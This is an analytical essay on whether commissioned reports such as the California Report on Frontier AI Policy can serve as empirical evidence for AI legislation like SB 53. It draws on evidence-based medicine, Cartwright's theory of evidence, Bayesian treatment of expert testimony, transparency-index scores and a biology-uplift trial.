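# Can policy reports serve as empirical evidence for AI legislation?

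## What commissioned AI policy reports are and why legislators cite them

A commissioned report is a document that a government asks outside experts to write. The experts review what researchers know about a subject and usually recommend what the government should do about it. In the past few years governments have begun to order such reports on advanced artificial intelligence (AI), where the science is young and few legislators have any training. Legislators then cite the reports as evidence for their bills.

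On 29 September 2024, for example, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an AI safety bill, SB 1047, and asked three scholars to study the subject. Their working group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, by Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, on 17 June 2025. Newsom signed a narrower bill, SB 53, on 29 September 2025. The Legislature cites the report by name in the bill's opening section.

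### Frontier models and how a law picks them out

Bommasani and colleagues start with foundation models, which are general-purpose AI systems that take large amounts of data and computing power to build and can be used in many different applications. Frontier models are the most capable foundation models of their time. The examples they gave in March 2025, all since superseded, include OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1.

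"Most capable" is too vague for a statute, because a company has to be able to tell whether the law covers it. Lawmakers have mostly used the amount of computation instead, measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs). A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication, on numbers in the format computers use for decimals. The laws count the total operations used to train a model, not the operations per second. SB 53, reproduced unofficially in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning. A machine performing 10^18 operations per second would take a little over three years to perform that many.

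The two definitions can cover different models. A model that reaches top performance with unusually little computation is a frontier model under the report's definition but may not be one under the statute's.

### Measurements, syntheses and recommendations

Different statements in a report of this kind need different kinds of checking. Some repeat the result of a primary study, meaning research that itself observes or measures something. For instance, Bommasani and colleagues cite another team's study when they write that o3 outperforms 94% of expert virologists.

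Other statements come from an evidence synthesis, a review that gathers primary studies and summarizes what they show together. The California report bases most of its account of AI's capabilities and potential harms on one synthesis, the International AI Safety Report, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio with contributions from 96 experts. It cites that synthesis for the judgement that evidence of harm from scams and biased outputs is well established, while evidence on AI-enabled biological attacks is unclear but growing. Such judgements depend on which studies the reviewers gathered and how they weighed them, because no single experiment yields them.

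Policy reports also make recommendations, such as requiring AI developers to report harmful incidents while letting users report them voluntarily. Measurements can strengthen or weaken the case for a recommendation but cannot settle it, because it also depends on what a government wants, what trade-offs it will accept and how companies will respond to the rule.

A legislator who takes the virology figure from the report is also two steps removed from the original research, because the report took the figure from the people who ran the comparison. The figure may have been passed on accurately, but if a qualification was lost at either step, nobody will find it by reading the bill.

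### From SB 1047 to SB 53

Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, wrote both bills. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a staff analysis for a July 2025 hearing, summarises the earlier one, SB 1047. That bill would have required developers of frontier models to adopt safety protocols before training, keep the ability to shut a model down, and assess risks and put safeguards in place before release, subject to outside audits. It would also have created a new state agency to oversee the field and banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe.

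Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected mainly to the bill's focus on the largest and most expensive models. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, and that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. He said a California-only approach might well be warranted, but any such approach "must be based on empirical evidence and science", and he would not settle for a solution without "an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities".

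Newsom did not define a trajectory analysis. The natural reading is a study of how fast AI capabilities are growing and in what direction. Nor did he set out how strong the evidence would have to be. He did exclude the strictest possible standard, because he agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. Whatever counted as empirical evidence therefore had to include something besides catastrophes that had already happened: tests of models, say, or forecasts. (His own claim about small models was an empirical one, and he offered no evidence for it.)

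In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Wiener said that leading AI experts had crafted the bill and that any implication that it lacked a basis in empirical evidence was "patently absurd". The two men were partly addressing different questions. Wiener was defending the claim that the risks were real, which Newsom had already granted. Newsom objected to using model size and cost to decide which models to regulate, and evidence that the risks are real does not show that those are the right criteria.

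On the day of the veto, the Governor of California's announcement *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (2024) named the people who would supply the missing analysis: Fei-Fei Li, co-director of Stanford's institute for human-centered AI; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank; and Jennifer Tour Chayes, dean of computing at the University of California, Berkeley. Their task was to help the state develop "workable guardrails", focusing on a "science-based trajectory analysis" of frontier models.

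By December the plan had changed somewhat. In the *Update from the Co-Leads of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, 2024), the three leads promised to publish a draft reviewing recent research on capabilities and risks, take public comment, and then produce a final version for the governor and the Legislature. They published the draft on 18 March 2025, received more than 60 submissions, and released the final text in June.

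Only about four of the report's nearly forty body pages describe current capabilities, current risks and recent change. Much of the rest is historical cases and advice on policy design. On how fast capabilities will advance, the question closest to Newsom's request, the report repeats the International AI Safety Report's finding that experts disagree and that there is partial evidence for slow, rapid and extremely rapid progress. *As Trump moves to decimate state AI laws* (Governor of California, 2025) nevertheless presents the report as a framework based on an "empirical, science-based analysis" of the technology, which describes those four pages better than the report as a whole.

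Wiener had already introduced SB 53 by then, on 7 January 2025, and the Senate had passed it on 28 May, according to FastDemocracy's bill-tracking page *Artificial intelligence models* (2025). At that stage it was mainly a bill to protect whistleblowers at AI companies. After the final report came out, Wiener added duties to publish safety protocols and report serious incidents, according to *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* (2025), a July account by the policy-tracking firm MultiState. Amendments in September narrowed the bill again. The Assembly passed it on 12 September, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

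Some provisions of SB 53 came from before the working group's report. Whistleblower protections and a plan for a public computing cluster were already in SB 1047, the bill that Newsom had vetoed. MultiState also found it surprising how closely the working group's principles echoed the vetoed bill, and suggested that the report "perhaps gave the green light" to Wiener's expansion. On that account, the report gave Wiener political permission more than ideas.

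### What the working group recommended

Bommasani and colleagues propose eight principles for policymakers. Targeted rules should balance AI's benefits against its material risks. Policymakers should draw on a broad range of evidence, including history and simulations as well as observed harm. They should attend to early design choices, which are hard to reverse later, as the internet's lasting security weaknesses illustrate. They should create incentives for companies to publish information about their systems that outsiders can verify, which protects consumers and gives careful firms some credit. AI developers should be more transparent, because they are opaque in key areas. To increase transparency, policymakers should use whistleblower protections, third-party evaluations and the sharing of information with the public. They should also set up a system for reporting adverse events, so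 that regulators learn what goes wrong after a model's release. Where a rule applies only above a threshold, lawmakers should choose one that suits the rule's purpose and should be able to change it.

Evidence bears on some of these far more than on others. Hardly anybody opposes balancing benefits and risks, and it is hard to imagine a study that would count against doing so. Whether AI developers are opaque, however, is a question of fact. Evidence that they are includes the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers on what they disclose. The average score for information about how models affect people once in use was 15%.

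Bommasani and colleagues also state that they take no side on any particular bill or regulation. In *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, a press release issued while SB 53 was waiting for Newsom's signature, Senator Scott Wiener's office said the bill "enacts recommendations" of the working group. A few paragraphs later, the office acknowledged that the report endorses no specific legislation.

### Why legislators lean on such a report

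A bill can open with findings, in which the legislature records the facts and reasons behind it. In the findings of SB 53, the Legislature declares that the working group "has recommended sound principles" and repeats several of them almost word for word. The working group had named whistleblower protections, third-party evaluations and public information sharing as key instruments, but the finding omits third-party evaluations. By then, the bill no longer required independent audits, according to the September analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025).

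Further down, the Legislature also cites the report, along with testimony at hearings, as a sign that AI capabilities have advanced in ways that could pose catastrophic risk. This is a factual claim, so the Legislature is using the report both as an authority on good policy and as a source on the state of the technology. The report could be reliable for one of those purposes but not the other.

A bill's author has clear reasons to cite the report, whether or not it is right. Newsom had rejected SB 1047 for lack of empirical analysis, and a study he had commissioned himself was the obvious way to meet that objection. According to MultiState, Li had lobbied against SB 1047, and agreement from a former opponent is more persuasive in politics than agreement from an ally. A committee member also has time to read one report, but not the more than 140 works it cites.

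People close to SB 53 have differed in how strongly they link it to the report. Wiener's office said the bill "enacts" recommendations from the report, while committee staff wrote that it "seeks to implement" them. Newsom (2025), in *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message*, wrote that it "builds on the work of this report". Li, Cuéllar and Chayes, who led the work on the report, made the smallest claim. Their joint statement, in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), credits the law with moving "towards" the principles they had outlined.

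Legislators have continued to cite the report of the governor's panel since SB 53. On 9 September 2026 Newsom signed SB 813, which sets criteria for designating independent organisations to assess AI systems. Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, presented it in *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* as codifying one of the panel's main recommendations. The scheme is voluntary, but legislators have now used the same report to justify both a law that sets up outside assessment and one, SB 53, from which they had removed mandatory audits.

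### Three questions that a citation runs together

When a legislator writes that a bill rests on a report, a reader has three separate things to check.

Checking whether a factual claim in the report is true, such as the virology figure, means going back to the study to see what the researchers tested and how.

The facts in a policy report can be accurate without supporting its recommendations. Bommasani and colleagues recount how tobacco companies hid their own research on smoking, and they draw the lesson that governments should secure transparency and independent verification from AI developers. That lesson might not carry over if AI companies differ from tobacco companies in relevant ways. Some people who commented on the draft made this objection, pointing to the safety reports that AI companies already publish voluntarily. Bommasani and colleagues say they are not suggesting that the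 two industries share the same motives. Their case therefore has to rest on the narrower claim that a company which knows more about its product's risks than anyone else has reasons not to disclose them.

The third question is whether the recommendations support the wording of the bill. They may fall well short of that even when the first two answers are yes. The version of SB 53 before the Assembly committee in July 2025 counted a risk as catastrophic if it could kill or seriously injure more than 100 people. In the version Newsom signed, the threshold is 50. The report had been final since 17 June and did not change between the two versions, so it cannot explain the new threshold. Fifty may be a sensible number, but defending it requires reasons from outside the report.

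## Whether a report is itself evidence

In SB 53, the Legislature cites the California Report as a sign that AI could pose catastrophic risk. This assumes that a report can itself be evidence, not just a guide to where the evidence is. Doctors, philosophers and policy analysts have all debated this, and what a legislator can conclude from a citation depends on which answer is right.

Bommasani and colleagues write that evidence had grown, even in the three months since their draft, that foundation models add to the risk of novices obtaining chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They support this mostly with documents that AI companies published about their own models. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI wrote that several of its biology tests indicated its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats.

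### Opinion and evidence in medicine

Evidence-based medicine, a movement that took shape in the 1990s, ranks types of study by how well they guard against error. Randomised controlled trials, which assign treatments by chance, rank highest, and expert opinion has usually ranked lowest. Schünemann, Zhang and Oxman argue in *Distinguishing opinion from evidence in guidelines* (2019) that expert opinion does not belong in the ranking.

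A surgeon who reports operating on 100 patients with prostate cancer, none of whom died of it, is giving evidence, but saying only that the operation works is giving an opinion, even if it rests on the same 100 patients. Those patients may have had slow cancers that would not have killed them anyway, and a listener who hears only the conclusion cannot raise that possibility.

Schünemann and colleagues accept that expert opinion is "nearly always based on evidence", but object that the listener cannot see that evidence. Where research is scarce, they want guideline panels to collect experts' observations on a structured form and appraise them like any other data. They did this for a rare clotting disorder, asking specialists how many patients they had seen and how large the effects of various treatments were. They rated the certainty of the pooled answers as very low.

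By this standard, the weapons sentence is an opinion about evidence. So is OpenAI's phrase "on the cusp", which is the company's interpretation of its own tests. A legislator who wanted evidence in the strict sense would have to examine the test questions and scores.

However, a report can be evidence under the definition given by Schünemann and colleagues, which covers facts, actual or asserted, that someone intends to use in support of a conclusion. It is a fact that a group of prominent scholars spent months on the subject and judged the evidence to have grown, and a legislator can use that fact to support a conclusion. The strict view is still right that nobody can tell how much the scholars' judgement is worth without seeing what they relied on.

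Some specialists in evidence-based healthcare also reject the exclusion. JBI's *Evidence from expert opinion Definition*, part of a manual for people who review health research, accepts that rigorous studies are superior but objects to dismissing expert opinion as "non-evidence" where such studies are lacking. For instance, experts hear about unpublished studies with negative results, which an outsider would have trouble finding.

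Still, the basis for expert claims is sometimes hidden. *What does expert opinion in guidelines mean* examined 69 medical guidelines containing 2,390 recommendations, 907 of which the guideline writers had labelled as expert opinion. In 91% of those cases, the writers gave no rationale for using the label. When they cited evidence, it most often came from studies that had not addressed the question at hand. Bommasani and colleagues do better because they cite the company documents behind the weapons sentence, so readers can look them up.

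### Evidence as part of an argument

The public policy scholar Giandomenico Majone defined evidence by how people use it. In *The Craft of Applied Systems Analysis* (1980), he starts with data, the first results of observing or collecting something. Analysts turn data into information by methods such as averaging and curve fitting. Each time, they have to judge that the gain in clarity is worth the loss of detail, and that they have chosen a suitable model out of the many that would fit. Information becomes evidence only when someone uses it in an argument to convince an audience that a proposal is reasonable.

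The weapons sentence fits this account well. OpenAI published its biology results as part of an argument about how close its models were to its own threshold for high risk. In a report for the governor who had vetoed SB 1047, Bommasani and colleagues used the same results to help argue that the case for state action had become stronger since the veto. The results could be good evidence for the company's conclusion but poor evidence for the state's, because a law requires reasons that a decision about one model does not.

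Princen (2022), writing about evidence-based legislation, also questions the common picture of evidence as a "self-standing, objective description of facts about the world". In Majone's alternative view, testing a policy argument is "more social than logical" and depends on whether the argument meets the standards of a field or of its audience. A weakness of this view is that audiences can be fooled, and a young field may have few standards to apply. Bommasani and colleagues themselves call current methods of evaluating AI "nascent and ad hoc".

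In *Evidence, Argument and Prediction*, Cartwright (2013) holds that a well-established claim *e* is evidence for a hypothesis *h* only relative to a good argument that has *e* among its premises. An argument is good in this sense if all its premises are true and *h* follows from them deductively. The same test result can therefore be evidence for a hypothesis when combined with some premises and irrelevant to it when combined with others.

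Cartwright's standard is very demanding, because it implies that a false claim never has evidence and that two incompatible claims cannot both have it. Bommasani and colleagues report partial evidence for slow, rapid and extremely rapid progress in AI, but by this standard at most one of those forecasts has any evidence. Cartwright accepts this, but says people can still speak of evidence on both sides as long as they remember that each result counts only if there is a good argument behind it.

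Few legislators will find a deductive proof, but they can still apply the theory by writing out the premises behind a conclusion. A conclusion is never more certain than its weakest premise, and is usually less certain. If it depends on three independent premises that are each 80% likely to be true, the chance that all three are true is only about 51%.

### Carrying a result from one setting to another

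Cartwright worked out her theory for policy trials, where people often reason that a programme worked in one place and so will work in another. She writes the effect of a programme on person *i* as

y(i) = a + b(i)x(i) + z(i)

Here y is the outcome, x is the amount of the programme the person receives, a is a constant and z covers all the other causes. The term b(i) stands for everything that has to be in place for the programme to work on that person. An ideal trial measures the average of b(i), multiplied by the difference in x between the treated group and the control group. The average of b(i) could be smaller, or zero, in a population with different circumstances, even though the trial was faultless.

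Hardie (2012), who wrote the book *Evidence-Based Policy* with Cartwright, illustrates this with security cameras. If cameras reduce crime by getting offenders caught, there have to be enough police nearby to make arrests. If they work by deterrence, it may not matter whether the footage would stand up in court. A town that copied the cameras without knowing how they worked could easily leave out something they depended on, such as enough police nearby.

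To get from "it worked there" to "it will work here", Cartwright requires three premises:

1. The policy can play a causal role there.
2. If it can do so there, it can do so here.
3. The supporting factors it needs are present here, for at least some people.

A good trial supports only the claim about "there". Support for the other two has to come from theory and local knowledge.

A case comparison argues from how governments handled an earlier technology or industry. Like a trial's result, its lesson applies in a new setting only under certain conditions. The California Report's lesson from tobacco applies to AI only if secrecy delayed effective regulation of tobacco, secrecy could do similar damage in AI, and AI has whatever else disclosure needs to be useful.

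Secrecy was only part of the reason tobacco regulation was delayed. By the report's own account, outside researchers had robust evidence linking smoking to lung cancer in the 1950s, without the companies' files, but the first regulation came only in 1966. In between, the companies paid for research meant to create doubt and lobbied for a weak warning. A disclosure rule might not have stopped that lobbying.

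Outsiders cannot measure the harm from an AI catastrophe that has not happened, so they depend more on the companies' files than tobacco researchers did. But those files may contain less evidence. Tobacco companies had confirmed that smoking was harmful, whereas an AI company may have only a test score that its own staff are unsure how to interpret.

The argument is most vulnerable on its supporting factors. Bommasani and colleagues write that transparency alone is insufficient and that somebody independent has to verify what companies claim. In its July 2025 analysis of SB 53, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted the report's tobacco passage in support of the bill's disclosure rules, but stopped just before the paragraph about verification. The same analysis did propose compulsory audits from 2030, but the law as signed has none. Anyone who defends the law with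 the history of tobacco therefore has to explain why disclosure would work without the independent verification that the report calls necessary. Whistleblower protections might be part of the answer.

### What an expert endorsement is worth

Most legislators will never look at a biology test, but they can treat a report as testimony, the way a court treats an expert witness. A competent group's endorsement of a claim is indirect evidence that good studies support it, and so that it is true. The strength of that evidence depends on how much more likely the group is to endorse a claim if it is true than if it is false.

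Suppose a legislator thinks a claim is as likely to be true as false, and that a group of experts endorses 80% of true claims of this kind and 30% of false ones. (These numbers are only for illustration.) Out of 100 true claims and 100 false ones, the group would endorse 80 and 30 respectively. A claim it endorses therefore has 80 chances in 110 of being true. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the same answer:

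P(true | endorsed) = (0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5) ≈ 0.73

The group's endorsement raises the legislator's belief in the claim from 50% to about 73%, because the group endorses 80% of true claims and only 30% of false ones, a ratio of about 2.67. If it also endorsed 80% of false claims, the ratio would be 1 and its endorsement would provide no evidence, however eminent its members. The result also depends on the legislator's initial belief. A legislator who began at 10% would end at only about 23%.

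Suppose a second group, with the same rates, studies the question independently and also endorses the claim. The odds after the first report were 2.67 to 1. Multiplying by 2.67 again gives about 7.1 to 1, or a probability of 88%. But if the second group just repeats the first group's conclusion, it would have endorsed the claim whether or not the claim was true. Its endorsement then has a likelihood ratio of 1, and the probability stays at 73%.

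Many real cases fall between copying and independent checking. Suppose the second group is equally likely to have copied the claim or checked it afresh. Once the first group has endorsed the claim, the second will endorse it 90% of the time if it is true and 65% of the time if it is false. If the second group does endorse it, confidence in the claim rises to about 79%.

On the testimony view, the weapons sentence gives a legislator some reason to worry, because people better able than the legislator to interpret the companies' documents read them and thought the risk had increased. How strong that reason is depends on whether they would have written the same thing if the companies had been exaggerating. They might well have, since they relied largely on what the companies reported about themselves.

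Testimony also loses most of its value once a reader has read the studies. Someone who has examined OpenAI's tests learns little from hearing that a working group found them striking, except what the group's skill in interpretation adds. I think this explains much of the disagreement with the strict view.

Schünemann and colleagues were writing for panels that can ask an expert for research and have time to appraise it. But for a state senator with hundreds of bills to vote on, a policy report may be the best evidence available.

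Cartwright objects to measuring evidence this way. The philosopher Sherrilyn Roush had proposed that good evidence must, among other things, be more likely if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. The ratio used above compares those two probabilities. Cartwright replies that people have to judge how well the evidence supports the hypothesis before they can choose the probabilities sensibly. The objection has force here because nobody has a track record from which to calculate how often AI policy reports endorse false claims. Legislators cannot use the arithmetic to work out how likely a catastrophe is, but they can still use it to judge whether a second citation should add anything to the first.

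### Two reports with a shared source

The committee's July analysis cites both the International AI Safety Report and the California Report. The California Report's account of capabilities and risks draws mostly on the international one, whose leader, Yoshua Bengio, also reviewed the California draft. A reader who didn't know this could easily assume that two expert groups had reached the same conclusions separately.

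The overlap is clearest in a statement by Senator Wiener that the committee reproduces. Wiener credits the California Report with emphasising the growing evidence for severe harms such as "AI-enabled hacking or biological attacks, and loss of control". Those words come from a sentence in which Bommasani and colleagues summarise the international report. They describe the evidence as "unclear but growing", but Wiener's statement omits "unclear". On this point the California Report almost entirely repeats the international report, so it should hardly change the views of a legislator who has already taken the international report into account.

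Repeating a claim can add a little evidence, because it can involve some checking. Bommasani and colleagues chose to rely on the international report because they thought it was of high quality. If they would have refused to rely on a bad report, their choice is a small piece of evidence for the international report's claims.

They also added newer material, including the international report from January 2025 and, in support of the weapons sentence, some company documents from February, April and May. This material could raise a legislator's belief further. But two reports are independent in the sense Bayes' rule requires only if their mistakes are unrelated, and separate authors who trust the same faulty test will make related mistakes. It is safer to count the underlying studies than the reports that cite them.

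Agreement between two reports does not amount to a scientific consensus either. In *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, Bommasani (2025) distinguishes between generating evidence, synthesising it and forming a consensus about it. He considers the international report the best synthesis available for AI policy, but argues that no genuine process yet exists for forming a consensus and that NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference, should create one. Three months earlier, he and his colleagues on the California Report had described the international report as an effort "to forge expert consensus".

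### The California Report's own definition

Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that much of their material would fail a medical standard. They interpret evidence broadly, as "systematic analysis" that considers emerging science and the wider context of the technology. They argue that medicine can prioritise randomised trials because its scientific foundations are stronger. AI does not yet have a rigorous science of evaluation, so they also draw on historical cases, modelling and simulations.

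Legislators have good reason to accept evidence other than trials and observed harms. If they accepted only those, they could do nothing about a new danger until it had hurt people, and Newsom had already rejected waiting for a catastrophe. Bommasani and colleagues point out that nobody has to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would cause extensive harm.

The nuclear example also shows the limits of the argument. That prediction is reliable because it rests on well-tested physics, and AI has no comparable theory. The definition was broadened because the science is immature. That immaturity can justify using weaker evidence when there is nothing better, but it does not make the evidence stronger.

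The weapons sentence easily passes this test because it belongs to a systematic analysis of recent science. The report as a whole passes too, but so would almost any careful report, so the definition is a poor way to decide whether Newsom's demand for "empirical evidence" was met. Bommasani's later paper defines a narrower term, "rigorous evidence," as information from methods that are transparent, replicable and sound. A company's test would qualify only if the company disclosed enough for someone else to repeat it.

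### Why a recommendation is not a finding

The discussion so far concerns factual claims. A report's recommendations say what somebody should do, and facts alone cannot establish them. An argument for action also needs at least one premise about what is worth having or avoiding, which science does not supply. The point goes back to the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, who observed that an "ought" does not follow from an "is". Majone used it against analysts who called their advice "scientifically based".

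Take the recommendation that AI developers should disclose more about their safety practices. Written out, the argument might run:

1. Developers now disclose little about these practices.
2. A legal duty would make them disclose more, at some cost to them.
3. The additional information is worth that cost.
4. Therefore the state should impose the duty.

Researchers can measure how much developers disclose and try to predict what a duty to disclose would change. Whether the information is worth the burden of disclosing it depends on how much weight a person gives to public safety, commercial freedom and the speed of innovation, so two legislators could agree on every fact and still vote differently.

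Medicine has the same problem even when its evidence is excellent. Djulbegovic and Guyatt (2019), in *Evidence vs Consensus in Clinical Practice Guidelines*, mention chemotherapy that prolongs life only slightly and has adverse effects. A trial can measure the extra weeks and the side effects, but not whether the extra weeks are worth the side effects. Djulbegovic and Guyatt conclude that contrasting "evidence-based" guidelines with "consensus-based" ones is misleading, because both require consensus.

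Even when everyone shares a value, a finding about a rule's effects may not settle whether to adopt it. Everyone wants to prevent a pandemic, but a finding that a rule would prevent one would nearly settle the matter only if the rule had no drawbacks and was certain to work. The blogger Milan, in *Producers of policy arguments*, quotes a passage on this from Majone's 1989 book *Evidence, Argument, and Persuasion in the Policy Process*. Majone allows that a policy choice could be proved right, but only in an artificially restricted setting where, among other things, nobody disagrees about values and the analyst knows every consequence of every option.

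Making a recommendation conditional can make it testable. For example, "If the state wants to learn about AI accidents sooner, it should require developers to report them" is largely a prediction about what reporting rules achieve, so evidence can count for or against it. The legislature then has to decide how much it wants the information, and can take responsibility for that decision instead of attributing it to the experts.

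The committee's analysis mixes the two kinds of statement. Bommasani and colleagues recommend that policymakers concentrate on marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what society is "accustomed to" from earlier technology such as search engines. This involves a value judgement, since people can be accustomed to a risk they ought not to accept. The committee quotes the recommendation and then states, without citing a study, that each dangerous capability in the bill would have required expert knowledge before frontier models existed. This is the committee's own answer to a question the working group only recommended asking. Testing it would require comparing what people can do with a model to what they can do with a search engine alone.

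## How to grade the claims inside a report

A hurried reader of the committee's analysis could mistake a factual claim or a recommendation for a finding. Checking a report's claims one at a time guards against this.

### Four steps

1. Split the report into separate claims.
2. Label each one as a measurement, a company self-report, a synthesis, a forecast, a case comparison or a value judgement.
3. Trace it to the people who first made it, and compare their wording with the report's.
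4. Ask what finding would show it to be false.

One sentence often contains several claims, so it is important to split them before grading. In the California Report, Bommasani and colleagues write that the most influential developers of foundation models "are extremely opaque on critical topics". Researchers can measure how much developers disclose, but calling a topic critical is a value judgement, and whether a study covers the most influential developers depends on which ones the researchers included.

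A reader can use a claim's label to decide what to check. For a measurement, the reader should check what the researchers tested and on whom. A company self-report describes the company's own product, so the reader should also ask whether an outsider could repeat the test. A synthesis is only as good as the reviewers' choice of studies, and a forecast needs a date. A case comparison needs premises like those Cartwright requires for applying a policy in a new place.

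Value judgements often rest on factual premises that a reader can check. For example, Bommasani and colleagues argue that policy should often favour public disclosure, because journalists, academics and other citizens are often the first to notice harm from a technology. A historian could test that premise, though not the value judgement.

The last step exposes claims that are too vague to help. Bommasani and colleagues write that without safeguards powerful AI "could induce severe and, in some cases, potentially irreversible harms". Almost no finding would count against a claim that something "could" happen. The claim may well be true, but it gives a legislator no reason to prefer one rule to another.

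A claim that passes these checks still needs a grade, which depends on the provision it has to support. The grade should reflect how strong the evidence for the claim is and how closely the claim matches what the provision assumes. A rough measurement of what the provision assumes can be more useful than a precise measurement of something else.

The eight claims below come from the California Report. The transparency scores are from *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024). The risk level and the forecast are from system cards, which companies publish to describe a model's tests and risks.

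| Claim | Kind | Origin | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers average 34% for transparency about training data, 31% about risk mitigation and 15% about downstream impact | Measurement | Bommasani and colleagues, 2024 index | Clearly higher averages when other people score the same disclosures |
| OpenAI's o3 outperforms 94% of expert virologists | Measurement | The Virology Capabilities Test | A repeat of the test in which more virologists beat the model |
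| Risk was "Medium" for weapons, cybersecurity and autonomy in February 2025 | Company self-report | OpenAI system card | A different rating from outside testers with the same access |
| Evidence of harm is established for some risks and "unclear but growing" for others | Synthesis | International AI Safety Report, January 2025 | Studies that the reviewers missed, or newer ones that move a risk between the groups |
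| Models will cross OpenAI's high-risk threshold for biology "in the near future" | Forecast | OpenAI system card, April 2025 | Nothing definite, because the forecast has no date |
| Models cannot carry out multi-day programming or research projects alone | Synthesis | International AI Safety Report, January 2025 | A model that can |
| Tobacco and energy companies misled the public, so somebody independent should verify AI companies' claims | Case comparison | Histories of the two industries | Evidence that verification would not have changed policy, or that AI differs in a way that matters |
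| Policy should often favour disclosure to the public | Value judgement | The working group | For the factual premise, evidence that the public rarely spots such harms first |

### What the transparency averages measure

Rishi Bommasani, the index's first author, was also a lead writer of the California Report. His team asked 19 developers to report on their main model against 100 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether the developer discloses how much computation it used in training. Fourteen agreed, and two researchers scored each of the 1,400 answers separately. They gave the same score on 85.3% of them and settled the other 206 by discussion. Developers could contest their scores and disclose more before publication. The average for a topic is the share of its indicators that the developers satisfied.

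The three averages in the California Report match those in the index, but they make the industry look worse than the index as a whole does. The California Report leaves out the overall average of 58 out of 100, which was up from 37 about six months earlier. It also calls downstream impact the area of "systemically worst transparency". That is true only among the index's larger topics, because access to training data, a smaller topic, scored 7%.

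A point on the index means that a developer disclosed something, not that the disclosure was accurate or the practice safe. For instance, the average score for data labour, the human work of creating training data, rose from 17% to 50% between the first two editions, largely because more companies reported using no outside workers for it. The averages also exclude five developers, including xAI, that sent no report. If these developers are less open than those that did, the averages overstate the industry's openness.

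For SB 53, the 31% for risk mitigation matters most because the law makes developers publish their safety protocols. The 15% for downstream impact is the most striking number, but it is the least relevant. The four impact indicators that no developer satisfied cover the market sectors and individuals a model affects, reports on its usage, and where its users are. Publishing safety protocols and reporting serious incidents would reveal little of this information.

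A later edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), reports that the average fell to about 41 across 13 companies and describes this as a reversal of earlier progress. However, the team also changed most of the test. Only 9 indicators stayed the same, 55 were new, and the other 36 were altered, split or merged from old ones. The team also set a stricter standard for several indicators. Only seven companies sent reports, so the team searched for public information on the other six. The 17-point fall therefore reflects both real change and a harder test. Better evidence of decline comes from companies that stopped disclosing something. AI21 Labs, for instance, disclosed its training computation, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025.

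The same caution applies to improved scores. The average score for impact rose from 15% to 29%, but Wan and colleagues kept only one of the old indicators on that topic. Three companies, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, scored above 70% on impact, while the other ten averaged about 13%. A legislator could not use these figures to show that openness about impact had doubled.

The average score for risk mitigation was 37% in 2025, though Anthropic and OpenAI each scored 80%, Google scored 40%, and Meta and xAI scored zero. These differences matter for SB 53 because a duty to disclose would probably change much more at Meta and xAI than at Anthropic or OpenAI. But none of the 13 companies published enough for outsiders to reproduce its tests of those mitigations.

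The broad claim that developers as a group leave large gaps in what they disclose has held up after changes to the indicators, companies and method. It is among the best-supported factual claims in the California Report. It is not evidence that disclosure makes models safer, which the index was not designed to test.

### A virology test and a laboratory trial

The o3 claim comes from the Virology Capabilities Test, which Jasper Götting and colleagues published in 2025. The test covers laboratory methods and troubleshooting experiments, and it leaves out explicitly hazardous material. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says it measures "risk-relevant virology knowledge rather than end-to-end biological misuse capability". The report gives results only for the questions without images and warns against treating them as results on the full test, where most questions need images. Anyone comparing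 a newer model with o3 has to check that both answered the same questions.

A law about catastrophic risk depends instead on whether a person with little training could do serious harm with a model's help. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) came much closer to testing that. In the summer of 2025, the researchers gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience eight weeks in a real laboratory to work on five tasks that together represent the process of producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 77 participants to use AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The AI group had o3 and other leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, without the classifiers that normally screen for dangerous requests.

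The main outcome, registered in advance, was completing the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter or multiplying it by about two and a half.

The interval is wide because very few participants succeeded. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the actual rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that AI had no effect.

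Other results point to a modest benefit. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the other group, but this difference was also not statistically significant. People with AI also got further through the steps of most tasks. Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI multiplies success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose that analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main outcome.

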